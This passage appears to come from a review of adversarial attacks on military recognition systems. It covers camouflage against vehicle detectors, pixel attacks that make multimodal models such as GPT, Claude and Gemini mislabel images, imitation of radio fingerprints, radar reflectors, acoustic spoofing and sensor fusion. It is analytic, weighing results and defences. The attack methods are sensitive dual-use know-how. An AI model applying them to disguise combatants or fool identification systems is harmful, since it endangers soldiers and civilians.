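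An enemy can get past a camera by avoiding detection, but passing as a friend is more useful once the network combines several sensors. If radar detects an object where the camera detects nothing, the fusion centre has a reason to look again. It has less reason to do so if the camera identifies the object as a friendly truck, because the two sensors then seem to agree.

### Camouflage in edited and rendered images

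*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs. One version makes the vehicle look like its immediate surroundings, and the other makes it look like something common in that kind of scene, such as trees or grass. The team, which worked with the US Army Research Laboratory, tested the attack on 728 aerial images of cars in New Zealand and 400 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

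In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a detailed, relightable 3D model of a car and searched for a single paint pattern that would still work in the worst viewing conditions. They tested it on 4,320 images from a driving simulator, covering six kinds of weather, four distances and views from ground level to directly overhead.

A third study, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, concerns people instead of vehicles. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) put patterns in ordinary camouflage colours on the clothes of computer-generated people.

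| Images | Detector that the attacker knew | AP without the attack | AP with the attack | Detectors that the attacker had not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs, cars edited | Faster R-CNN or ViTDet | 98 | 11–28 | AP of 11–39 |
| COCO photographs, vehicles edited | Faster R-CNN or ViTDet | 86–91 | 13–19 | AP of 30–40 |
| Rendered car in a simulator | YOLOv3 | 53 | 2 | AP of 2–25 on five detectors, 67–74 on two larger ones |
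| Rendered people in patterned clothes | YOLOv10b | 59–70 | 26–29 | Average loss of 18–51 points across YOLO versions |

Every figure in the table comes from edited or rendered images. The rows can't be compared because the last one uses a stricter version of AP and the scores before the attacks differ. In the simulator, YOLOv3 scored only 53 on a car with no camouflage, so many of the views were difficult even without it.

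All three studies outperformed at least one alternative, but the comparisons vary in quality. Two earlier ways of restyling a vehicle, tested on the same photographs as Fang and colleagues' method, left AP between 60 and 91, and four methods based on noise or patches left it between 73 and 98. However, the restyling methods were designed to attack classifiers, and Fang and colleagues had to adapt them to detectors. Lou and colleagues made a closer comparison, with eight earlier vehicle camouflages. These left an average AP of 13 to 48 across six detectors, against 7 for the new one. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also relied on the simulator and described one of the eight, a pattern that left an average AP of 18.

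The Fraunhofer study has the most informative control. The first AP figure in its row is for people already wearing a random pattern in the same colours, so the fall to 26–29 is due to the pattern's arrangement, not its colours. When the researchers kept the arrangement but changed the colours, most of the effect disappeared. Dust or faded paint might also weaken such a pattern, but this would need a physical test, and the researchers claim no physical effect.

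Without a control of this kind, it is hard to say how much of Fang and colleagues' result is ordinary camouflage. A 4.5-metre car is only about 36 pixels long in their aerial images. At that size, a car with the colour and texture of the surrounding grass would be hard for anyone to find, whether or not the pattern also exploits a weakness in the model. Fang and colleagues asked people which method best matched the vehicle to its reference area, and people chose theirs 53 per cent of the time in one version and 85 per cent in the other. This measures how well the paint blends in, but not whether a human analyst would miss the vehicle.

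Both vehicle studies included a small physical test. Fang and colleagues projected their designs onto 3D-printed models, and the detector's confidence clearly dropped. Lou and colleagues stuck a printed version of their pattern on a toy car and photographed the car from at most half a metre away. AP on the known detector fell from 91 to 28, a loss of about 70 per cent, compared with 96 per cent in the simulator. Tests on full-sized objects outdoors are harder and belong under field trials.

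Lou and colleagues also explain that earlier patterns were fragile because designers had optimised them for average performance, which left some combinations of angle, distance and light in which the detector still found the car. A drone that circles a vehicle will pass through many such combinations, and one clear detection may be enough to make an operator look more closely. The new method reduces these failures, at least in simulation, so a second look from another angle is a useful defence but should not be the only one.

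### Which wrong label a vehicle gets

A confusion table, which counts how often a model mistakes each class for each of the others, shows more about confusion between friend and foe than AP does. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) gives such tables for radar images of military vehicles. When an attack succeeded, the model mostly mistook each type of vehicle for only two to five others. For example, it usually mistook the D7, a bulldozer, for a ZIL-131 truck, a ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun or a T-62 tank. The pattern was similar across attacks and models. It was also roughly symmetric, so if a model often mistook one type for another, it tended to make the reverse mistake too.

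This limits an attacker, but perhaps not by much. Suppose that a classifier distinguishes ten types of vehicle, six used by the enemy and four by friendly forces, and that it easily mistakes each type for three others. If those three were selected at random, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the three for a given enemy type was friendly. Any of the four friendly labels would serve the attacker's purpose. Real armies also use vehicles of similar shapes for similar jobs, which probably makes the chance higher still.

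A defender can use the same table. If attacks tend to make a model mistake an enemy tank for one of two friendly types, a report of either type warrants a second check, while a report of a friendly type that nothing is easily mistaken for warrants more trust. An army could draw up this table for its own models before deploying them, but it is less clear how far the table would apply to another model. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which added artificial fog to satellite images of landscapes, found that errors were again concentrated in certain classes, but that the classes varied with the model's design. The consistency in the radar images may come from the vehicles themselves, as the radar study suggests, and may not extend to other kinds of image.

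The fog study also shows that an attacker can sometimes choose the label a model assigns. On one set of satellite images, its attacks produced the chosen label 99.9 per cent of the time on average. Attacks that transfer to an unfamiliar model rarely succeed this often, so the figure probably reflects good knowledge of the models under attack.

### Multimodal models

The detectors in these camouflage studies are mostly several years old, and YOLOv3 dates from 2018. By 2026, an army could instead ask a multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, what a drone image shows. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that commercial models marked targets, often including civilians and ambulances, in mostly computer-generated drone images. It did not evaluate the models' accuracy.

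Evidence is mixed on whether older disguises still work against newer models. Fang and colleagues asked two open multimodal models, moondream2 and InternVL3, whether an image contained a vehicle. Accuracy fell from 96 per cent to about 11 per cent on the aerial images and from 88 to about 32 per cent on the COCO photographs, although the attack had been built against ordinary detectors. Lou and colleagues' pattern, which stopped YOLOv3 from detecting almost anything, had much less effect on GLIP and DINO, two larger detectors that they call vision foundation models. GLIP's AP fell from 94 to 67 and DINO's from 90 to 74. A detector with an AP of 74 still detects most targets, and neither model is a multimodal assistant like those of 2026, which weakens their claim that the pattern compromises even the most advanced vision systems.

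The difference may arise because Fang and colleagues' vehicles blend into the background, which removes information that any model would need, while Lou and colleagues' pattern depends more on weaknesses that the older detectors share. The two teams used different models and images, so their results can't settle this. If this explanation is right, better models will help more against patterns like Lou and colleagues' than against vehicles that blend into the background.

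In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) of the defence company Thales attacked four small open multimodal models by slightly changing pixels in stored images. They had full access to the part of each model that processes images. In a single illustration, a picture that still looks like a tank to a person makes the model describe an ambulance, so a foe is taken for a neutral. The success rates come instead from 1,000 random pairs of everyday images, such as a dog in a meadow and a bedside lamp. At least 93 per cent of attacks produced a wrong description, as judged by another language model, but only 2 to 47 per cent produced the description the attackers had chosen.

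The low success rates for chosen descriptions depend as much on the attack as on the models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates for attacks built on open models and transferred to commercial models to which the researchers had no access. In August 2026, on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, the attacks produced the chosen subject 56 to 61 per cent of the time with three versions of GPT-5.6, 76 per cent with Claude Opus 5 and 81 per cent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In an earlier round with six older commercial models, the method averaged 75 per cent. Seven previous methods, tried on the same six models and images, averaged between 0.1 and 59 per cent, so a test using only the weakest would have made the models seem almost immune.

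Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a judging model rated the description of the altered image at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to the description of the target image. This is a reasonable test of whether the subject has changed, but military labels would require a stricter one, since "a military truck" might pass whichever army the truck belongs to.

Newer models have not consistently been harder to fool. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), one attack succeeded about 69 per cent of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but 33 and 47 per cent on two small GPT-5 models. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the success rate rose from 69 per cent on Claude 4.6 to 77 per cent on Claude 4.7. Jia and colleagues had less success against Claude Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, but slightly more against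 Gemini 3.7 Flash than against 3.5 Flash. None of these tests included the newest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

*GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) came closest of these tests to military imagery because it used satellite pictures. It attacked general models and two models built for satellite images, GeoChat and TeoChat, with 500 pairs of landscape scenes. The specialised models offered no special protection and described the attacker's chosen scene 71 to 75 per cent of the time. In one example, an altered picture of a residential area led models to report a car park full of cars, so they described objects that were not there as well as mislabelling the scene.

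Fu and colleagues also tested each pair in both directions, making scene A pass for scene B and then the reverse. With GPT-5-mini, the attack worked 50 per cent of the time in one direction and 71 per cent in the other. The success rate for disguising a tank as an ambulance would therefore be a poor guide to the rate for disguising an ambulance as a tank, and an army would have to test each of the six confusions separately.

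All of these direct attacks on multimodal models change the image after the camera has taken it, which an enemy crew can't do by painting its vehicle. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposed a whole-vehicle pattern to mislead multimodal driving models, on the grounds that earlier attacks on such models could not be carried out physically or did not change the model's interpretation of the image.

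To change pixels, an enemy needs control of the camera or of a device that handles its images. Borrowed civilian cameras are an obvious target. With that control, the enemy may have simpler options, such as sending a false label or an old picture. Changing pixels is most useful when the images go to a model elsewhere and people may also look at them. An analyst who opened the altered picture would see a tank and have no reason to suspect the camera, even though the software had labeled the vehicle an ambulance. An army could catch the attack by having people check the software's labels on a sample of the pictures.

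## Laboratory attacks on radio, radar and acoustic identification

A vehicle well disguised from a camera still reflects radar, makes noise and shakes the ground, and its crew will probably use a radio. Classifiers can work with all of these signals, but they are vulnerable for much the same reason as image models: small changes to many inputs can add up. However, an attacker outside the network can only transmit a signal, not edit a radio classifier's input directly, and the signal changes as it passes through the air and the equipment at both ends. Many laboratory studies leave this step out, so a high success rate means little unless the reader knows where the false signal was introduced.

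### Recognising a transmitter by its flaws

Two radios of the same model produce slightly different signals even when they send the same message. One oscillator may run a little off its nominal frequency, for example, or one amplifier may distort the signal more than another. Manufacturers can reduce these flaws but not eliminate them. In radio fingerprinting, a receiver collects labelled signals from known devices and trains a classifier on them to tell the devices apart by their flaws.

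Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, describe the received signal as

*r* = *f*(*s*) ∗ *h* + *n*,

where *s* is the ideal signal, *f* is the distortion from the transmitter's hardware, *h* is the effect of the path through the air and *n* is noise. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here adds up the delayed and weakened copies of the signal that arrive by different routes. The classifier should respond only to *f*, but it receives *r*. If it learns *h* as well, it partly recognises a place instead of a device, and it may reject a friendly radio that has driven round a corner.

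Fingerprinting is attractive because it needs no shared secret, whereas the coded replies used in IFF depend on keys that somebody has to distribute, protect and replace. It also adds little to the radio protocol, which suits small, low-power devices. It could expose an enemy who has stolen a key but not the radio that used it. It doesn't help if the enemy has captured the radio, because the hardware flaws that make up the fingerprint come with it. Like other signatures, these flaws are also hard to replace once an enemy has learned to copy them.

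### Learning to imitate a transmitter

In *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020) reported an early test of imitating a transmitter's signals, funded by the US Army Research Office. In their simulation, a receiver used a neural network to determine whether a short signal, carrying eight bits of data, came from one intended transmitter. The attackers used their own transmitter and receiver to train a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of models trained against each other. The model at the transmitter generated imitations. The model at the receiver was trained to distinguish them from genuine signals, and its results were sent back to the transmitter. After training, the attackers needed only the transmitter.

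The attackers did not know the intended transmitter's waveform or flaws and had no access to the defender's classifier. They compensated by placing their receiver almost next to the defender's, where it picked up nearly the same signals.

The defender accepted 92.7 per cent of genuine signals and 7.9 per cent of random signals from other transmitters. It accepted replayed recordings of the intended transmitter 36.2 per cent of the time. A replayed signal keeps some of the original's pattern but carries the flaws of the attacker's hardware and the effects of a different path. The generative network learned to compensate for these differences, and its signals were accepted 76.2 per cent of the time. The next table shows how the acceptance rate changed with the number of antennas when the intended transmitter had one.

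| Attacker's antennas | Defender's antennas | Replayed signals accepted | Generated signals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36.2 | 76.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 47.6 | 88.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 45.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 33.2 | 62.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 37.4 | 81.2 |

Extra antennas give the attacker more ways to shape the signal and the defender more versions of it to compare. The generated signals were slightly better at fooling the defender when both sides had four antennas than when both had one, so a defender can't rely on extra antennas alone.

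If the only alternative to the genuine transmitter is a stranger sending random signals, acceptance by the classifier multiplies the odds that a signal is genuine by about 12 (0.927/0.079). If the alternative is the generative network, acceptance multiplies those odds by only 1.2, so it is almost no evidence that the signal is genuine.

The success rate depended heavily on where the attackers placed their equipment. It was 98.6 per cent when their transmitter was half as far from the intended transmitter as in the main test, and 54.6 per cent when it was twice as far. Moving the attackers' transmitter after training by even a tenth of the original distance, without retraining, lowered success from 76.2 to 65.2 per cent. With the attackers' receiver in other positions, success ranged from 61 to 98 per cent, with no simple relation to distance.

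All of these signals were simulated, with the hardware's flaws represented as a fixed phase shift for each antenna. The physical part of the study measured how quickly small processors could run the models, which took less than a millisecond. The attackers trained over the air, with their own receiver close to the defender's. On a battlefield, an enemy would have to get a receiver into that position, and the training transmissions might reveal the attack before it began.

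In 2025, Xu and colleagues simulated an attack in which a colluding receiver could be far from the defender's receiver, because it used fingerprint features designed to look the same wherever the receiver is. Designers want such features because devices move, but the features also let an enemy study a fingerprint from anywhere. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time under most of the simulated conditions, which included fading and movement, but the colluding receiver had a copy of the defender's classifier.

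Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, removed that advantage and used real devices. They recorded 31 Bluetooth boards of the same model with two receivers, one for the defender and one for the attacker. The attacker had no access to the defender's receiver or classifier. The method estimates a device's flaws from intercepted signals and applies them to a new message, so the attacker doesn't have to replay an old one. When the classifier knew 12 devices, it mistook more than 97 per cent of the imitations for the chosen device. Albousayri and Hamdaoui also tried Xu and colleagues' method, which worked very well with full access to the classifier and failed without it. The high success rate in the 2025 simulation therefore probably depended on access to the classifier.

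With all 31 devices enrolled, the success rate fell to between 39.6 and 50.3 per cent, depending on the version of the attack. As the number of devices grows, more of them have similar flaws, and the classifier also confuses genuine devices more often. This makes it harder to impersonate a particular radio, but it would give little protection to a large IoBT, because an enemy trying to pass as friendly succeeds if mistaken for any friendly device.

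The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because its classifier had to assign every signal, even random noise, to one of the known devices. The percentages measure how well an attacker can copy a chosen device. A military check would also have to reject devices outside the known set, as the classifier in the 2020 simulation did, and how well such a check would work against these imitations is unknown.

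The 97 per cent figure also comes from signals that the researchers fed directly into the classifier. When they transmitted the imitations over distances of 1.5 to 7 metres, including one set-up with a metal sheet in the way, the success rate fell as signal quality fell. Correcting for distortions from the attacker's transmitter recovered much of the loss. These tests are an advance on simulation, but they used stationary equipment indoors, at most 7 metres apart, and conditions between two moving vehicles in hilly country would be very different.

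In the same study, the attacks succeeded least often when the classifier used the phase derivative, which is the change in the signal's phase from one sample to the next, rather than the raw signal or another quantity calculated from it. The phase derivative also made the classifier most accurate at recognising genuine devices in new locations and channels. Part of the resistance to attack may have arisen because the attacker assumed that the defender used raw signals, and an attacker who expected the phase derivative might do better. Relying on a part of the signal that the attacker had not studied was a weaker defence, lowering the attacks' success by only 8.5 to 13.7 per cent on average.

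### Classifiers that decide who may transmit

Some radio classifiers judge whether a channel is free rather than which device is transmitting. A low-priority sensor in a shared band can use a neural network for this, since it may have to stay silent while a higher-priority user is transmitting. In *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*, Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) had an attacker pose as a higher-priority user while the sensor was listening. The sensor then made wrong decisions about when to transmit, and its throughput fell. The attacker did not need to copy any particular radio. In an IoBT, this attack could keep an honest sensor's report from reaching the fusion centre, so that a larger share of the reports the centre receives come from dishonest sensors.

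Sagduyu and colleagues explain why such attacks are harder than attacks on images. The attacker can't submit test inputs to the sensor's classifier and has to infer its decisions from what happens on the channel. The attacker also receives signals differently from the sensor because the two are in different places. Many attacks on classifiers that recognise a signal's modulation (the way it encodes data) add a small disturbance to somebody else's transmission. Shi and colleagues point out that getting the disturbance and the transmission to arrive at the same time is hard in practice.

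The attacker learns by watching, so in the proposed defence the sensor deliberately makes some wrong decisions to give it false training examples. A few wrong decisions have little effect on the attacker, but many reduce the sensor's performance even when nobody is attacking. Sagduyu and colleagues modelled the choice of how many to make as a game and found that the best number significantly raised throughput under attack. They tested the defence with a single background transmitter, which is much simpler than a crowded military band.

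### Radar images and echoes

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from successive positions into an image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud or smoke. A vehicle appears as a group of bright points where its metal surfaces and corners reflect the pulse back to the radar, and the pattern changes with the viewing angle. A classifier learns these patterns from labelled images of vehicles.

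People find SAR images hard to interpret, which is one reason to use software. It also means that an analyst who might notice an altered photograph may not be able to tell that a radar image has been altered, so the attacker has less need to keep the changes small.

The first attacks on SAR classifiers changed the stored image. Some researchers allowed only changes that looked physically plausible, but a plausible image does not show what an enemy would have to put on a vehicle to produce it. As with photographs, a purely digital attack also requires access to a device that handles the images, so hardening the radar's software or checking the integrity of its images could stop it.

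Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, studied changes that a physical object could cause. They simulated metal corner reflectors, which send a radar pulse strongly back towards its source, on and near a vehicle. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle. Without this assumption, but with full knowledge of the classifier, the simulated attack still fooled it 69.1 per cent of the time on average. When they positioned and oriented the same number of reflectors at random, while still covering every direction, the rate was 7.4 per cent. Most of the effect therefore came from the calculated arrangement.

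The attack was much more effective when the attacker knew the viewing angle. An attacker who knew it exactly could reach 99.2 per cent with a simpler arrangement, although that test used only the image for which the researchers had optimised the attack. If the attacker's estimate could be off by up to 45 degrees, the rate fell to 47.3 per cent. A force can therefore make the attack harder by varying the flight paths of its radar aircraft. Satellites are less helpful because their orbits are predictable.

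The attack was also designed to produce any wrong label, not a particular one. If the classifier mistakes one enemy tank for another, it still identifies the vehicle as an enemy. The simulation does not show how often the false label would be a friendly type, or whether it would stay the same across viewing angles. An operator should be suspicious if the same vehicle is labelled a tank from the north and a bulldozer from the east, so a second image may help even when both labels are wrong.

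The attacks had uneven results against classifiers they were not built on. Those built on the main model, AConvNet, worked even better on AlexNet, at 76.9 per cent, but those built on the other models generally weakened when transferred. MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest model to fool.

According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system. Their simulation left out pulses that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector, and cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. They also assumed that the attacker had accurate specifications of the radar and could mount every reflector precisely, even where a reflector might obstruct the vehicle's moving parts. The arrangement of reflectors becomes less effective when the vehicle moves to a new background. These limits suggest that a parked vehicle is a more realistic case than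 a moving one.

Physical experiments have come closer to imitating an echo than to fooling a classifier. An object's radar cross-section describes how strongly it reflects radar in each direction, and a radar can use it as a signature without forming an image. In *Programmable Electromagnetic Space via Metasurface Clusters* (2026), researchers built panels with electronically controlled reflections and measured them in an anechoic chamber, a room lined with radio-absorbing material. The panels closely reproduced the echoes of three other objects for three directions of illumination, with small errors in the direction of the strongest reflection.

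The experiment is physical evidence that one object can take on another's radar echo, but it did not test whether the altered echo would fool a classifier. The chamber also eliminated reflections from the ground, weather and other objects, and the researchers controlled the direction of the radar beam. An enemy would have to know or measure that direction and keep adjusting the panels as the radar moved. On a moving vehicle, the panels would also have to hide or imitate the frequency changes that wheels or tracks cause in parts of the echo.

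### Sound and ground vibration

Many battlefield sensors are microphones or geophones (instruments that measure ground vibration). They are cheap, use little power, work in the dark, and are hard to find because they transmit nothing while sensing. According to *Vehicle Classification Based on Seismic Signatures with Weighted Intrinsic Mode Functions* (2019), wind can seriously degrade acoustic sensors, while ground vibration gives a steadier signal in open country.

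A rotating machine produces a basic tone and harmonics at multiples of it. A two-bladed drone propeller turning 100 times a second produces a tone at 200 hertz, with harmonics at 400, 600 and so on. A typical four-cylinder car engine at 3,000 revolutions per minute fires 100 times a second, so its harmonics include the same frequencies. *EchoHawk* (2026), an open system for detecting drones by sound, therefore tests its classifiers on synthetic drone sounds mixed with those of ground vehicles, which overlap at low frequencies. To tell them apart, classifiers have to use the relative strength of the harmonics and how it changes as the vehicle passes.

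Vehicle recognition by sound and vibration can fail even without an attacker. Kimura, Li and colleagues tested it at an outdoor site for the IoBT research alliance in *On the Efficiency and Robustness of Vibration-based Foundation Models for IoT Sensing* (2024). Four sensor stations with microphones and geophones recorded an off-road vehicle, a car and two ground robots. The site was quiet on the first day. On the second, other research teams ran generators and walked past the sensors, and there was a strong wind. The researchers trained two ordinary models on the first day's recordings. One model's accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent on the first day to 54.5 per cent on the second, and the other's fell from 96.8 to 67.7 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 25 per cent.

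Models pre-trained on unlabelled recordings from elsewhere scored about 66 per cent on the noisy day, much better than one of the ordinary models and slightly worse than the other. The advantage of pre-training was clearer when the researchers had few labelled examples from the site. With a tenth of the labels, the weaker ordinary model scored 42 per cent on the noisy day and its pre-trained counterpart scored 69 per cent.

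Noise alone lowered the ordinary models' accuracy by 29 to 44 percentage points, so an enemy who parks a generator near a sensor may cause as many errors as one who designs a sound to fool it, although the generator doesn't let them choose which errors. A sudden fall in accuracy is poor evidence of an attack, because noise can cause it too. An experiment that uses only clean recordings can't show how many errors an attack adds to those that wind causes.

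Few attacks on acoustic vehicle classification have been published. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) describes one that corrupts the training data. Mislabelling 48 recordings made a classifier mistake 95.7 per cent of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. The attack requires access to the training data, and the result does not show whether a truck could sound like a car to a correctly trained model.

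The closest experiments on sounds presented to a trained model concern other tasks. In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked models that detect when everyday sound events, such as a door opening, start and stop. Their attack could fabricate an event that had not happened or hide one that had. It succeeded 82 per cent of the time on one model and 92 per cent on another. An older method succeeded more often, at 91 and 99 per cent, but also changed more of the events it was supposed to leave alone. A defender might notice those extra changes, so the newer attack could be more dangerous despite its lower success rate.

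Su and colleagues knew the models completely and altered the recordings digitally. An attacker outdoors has to add a sound to the vehicle's own noise, at the right moment and loud enough to reach the microphone. Removing the engine's sound is much harder than adding to it. Distance and echoes also change the false sound, and microphones in different places will each pick up a different mixture. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) also generated new everyday sounds, rather than altering existing recordings, and designed them to make a model mislabel them. When they played these sounds through a loudspeaker outdoors and recorded them again, 18 to 19 per cent still produced the chosen false label in an audio model that the attackers had not used.

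An attacker can also target systems that calculate position from sound. *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Drone Localization* (2025) examines how a single outside loudspeaker can interfere with drones that navigate by the sound of their own propellers. The attacker knows the localization model. The study also proposes a defence that reconstructs the interfering sound and separates it from the drone's own, without requiring a different kind of sensor.

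There appear to be no published attacks on systems that recognize vehicles by ground vibration. In the nearest work, *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) altered vibration signals to mislead models that look for faults in factory machines, and described such attacks as hardly studied. Spoofing a geophone is probably more difficult than spoofing a microphone, because a loudspeaker moves the ground very little and the soil between a vehicle and the sensor changes the vibration differently at every site. But nobody seems to have measured this difficulty, so an army that trusts its geophones more than its microphones is relying on physical intuition without experimental evidence.

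## Experiments on fooling several kinds of sensor at once

False paint changes how a vehicle looks to a camera but not how much heat its engine gives off, and a heater inside a decoy does not change the decoy's radar echo. Researchers hope that if an enemy fools one sensor, another will expose the deception, but they have recommended combining sensors more often than they have tested it. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the sensors of self-driving vehicles, the field where most of this work takes place. Only seven of the studies attacked systems that combine sensors. Sixteen proposed a multi-sensor defence, often without testing it against the attack they had described.

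### Three places to combine data

In early fusion, a single model receives the raw signals together, for example a visible image with the infrared image added as an extra channel. The model then processes false data from one sensor together with the data from the others, so there are no separate results for each sensor to compare.

In mid-level fusion, the system turns each sensor's data into features and then merges them. Features are numbers that a model has learned to calculate from its input. False features can outweigh true ones if the model has learned to rely on the spoofed sensor. However, a defender can compare the features from different sensors before merging them.

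In late fusion, each sensor's model makes its own decision, and the system then combines them. An operator can see that the camera and the radar disagree, but the effect of one deceived sensor still depends on the rule for combining decisions. Suppose a radar and a microphone each give odds of 19 to 1 that a vehicle is a foe, while a deceived camera gives odds of 999 to 1 that it is a friend. A majority vote would classify the vehicle as a foe. Multiplying the odds gives 361 to 999 that it is a foe, or a 27 per cent chance, because one very confident sensor outweighs two fairly confident ones. Models under attack often report very high confidence, so a cap on each sensor's weight is useful here too.

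### One deceived sensor among honest ones

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested whether two unaltered inputs can correct an altered third. Their model detected cars in street scenes from a colour image, a depth map from a laser scanner (lidar) and a depth map calculated from a pair of camera images. They altered one input at a time, digitally and with full knowledge of the model. With mid-level fusion, average precision (AP) on cars fell from 94 to 14 when they altered the colour image, to 2 for the lidar map and to 4 for the camera depth map. Averaging the outputs of three separate models did no better, with AP between 3 and 13.

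Even crude interference can have a large effect if it reaches the right sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, corrupted either the camera images or the radar data of five fusion models. Strong blur in the front camera lowered one object detector's average precision from 47 to 35, while removing 70 per cent of the radar points lowered it by less than two points. In a model that estimates distances, the strongest blur made the average error five times as large, while removing the radar points raised it by 3 per cent.

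False radar data has little effect mainly because the models rely little on radar, which is itself a weakness. Many such detectors use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar returns that match a proposal. If a disguise hides a vehicle from the camera, the system may discard the radar returns that would have revealed it. An army could test for this weakness by disconnecting each sensor in turn and counting the objects the model still detects.

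### Disguises for visible and infrared cameras

Appearance and heat are not as independent as the paint example suggests, because one material affects both. A surface emits thermal radiation at a rate of

*j* = *εσT*⁴,

where *T* is its absolute temperature, *σ* is a constant and *ε* is its emissivity, a property of the material between 0 and 1. Two materials of the same colour can have different emissivities, so a surface can show one pattern to an ordinary camera and another to a thermal one without any heater. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, used this link to design patches that mislead detectors in both kinds of image. They argue that the thermal pattern should survive changes in the weather, since *T* cancels out when one compares two materials at the same temperature.

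That argument holds only if the surface's own emission dominates. Surfaces also reflect heat from their surroundings, and those that emit least reflect most. With reflection included, the difference between two materials is roughly

(*ε*₁ − *ε*₂)*σ*(*T*⁴ − *T*ₛ⁴),

where *T*ₛ is the temperature of whatever the surface reflects. The pattern fades as the vehicle approaches that temperature. Huang and colleagues assume a vehicle warmer than its surroundings, which suits a running engine better than a truck that has stood under trees all night.

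*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) attacks the alignment between visible and infrared images. Fusion models rely on a vehicle appearing in the same place in both. The attack adds a camouflaged patch and shifts the vehicle slightly sideways in the infrared image, so the model merges the vehicle's visible features with infrared background.

The table compares these attacks with the adversarial clothing in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). An attack counts as a success if the detector failed to find the vehicle or person correctly, though the definitions differ slightly.

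| Attack | Detectors | Success of comparison attacks (%) | Success of new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material and heat, digital | Four YOLO versions, Faster R-CNN | Random patch 2–17; earlier two-sensor patches 21–73 | 64–86 |
| Alignment, digital | YOLOv8, C2Former, COMO | Adapted single-sensor attacks 2–63; earlier two-sensor patches 16–57 | 57–87 |
| Clothing, digital | Early, mid-level and late fusion; separate detectors | Random pattern 0–16; earlier two-sensor attacks 3–37 | 99–100 |
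| Clothing, real cameras | The same | Ordinary clothes 9–20; random pattern 9–22; earlier patch 21–33 | 61–79 |

Neither of the digital vehicle attacks was tested physically. In simulated snow, desert and city scenes at night, Huang and colleagues' success rate fell to between 54 and 59 per cent, although an earlier two-sensor patch reached only 15 to 21 per cent in the same scenes. The alignment attack has a more basic problem, since a vehicle can't shift its heat signature to one side. Zhu, Ming and colleagues say the shift represents the mismatch between images that two cameras take of a moving scene at slightly different times. An enemy can't control that mismatch without controlling a camera or its data. Against COMO, a fusion model, the camouflaged patch succeeded 44 per cent of the time without the shift and 60 per cent with it. A final refinement raised the rate to 64 per cent.

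The older attacks used for comparison in that study were not purely single-sensor, because Zhu, Ming and colleagues gave each one a counterpart in the other kind of image. One of them, designed for infrared, reached 63 per cent against COMO on drone images, almost the same as the new attack, but it did much less damage to overall detection, leaving an AP of 54 compared with 22 for the new attack.

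The clothing experiment is the strongest evidence that one object can fool both sensors in the real world. Five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, between morning and nightfall, while a phone and a thermal camera filmed them from every side at 2 to 15 metres. Across 5,220 pairs of images, the attack succeeded 71 per cent of the time on average. The detectors missed 9 to 20 per cent of people in ordinary clothes, so the clothing itself accounts for roughly 52 to 64 percentage points of the success rate.

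The level of fusion made little difference when the attacker had designed the clothes for that level. With real cameras, the attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time against early fusion, 77 per cent against mid-level fusion and 79 per cent against late fusion. With two separate detectors, the visible one missed 61 per cent of people and the thermal one 64 per cent. If an operator looks again whenever either detector reports someone, the two would together catch between 39 and 74 per cent of people, depending on how often they fail on the same image. The operator would also receive both detectors' false alarms.

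An attacker who guesses the wrong fusion design can do badly. In the digital tests, clothes designed for the early-fusion detector succeeded 11 per cent of the time against the late-fusion one and 1 per cent against the pair of separate detectors. But clothes designed against all the types together succeeded 76 to 99 per cent of the time on detectors that Zhu, Zeng and colleagues had not used to design them. Keeping the fusion design secret therefore gives limited protection.

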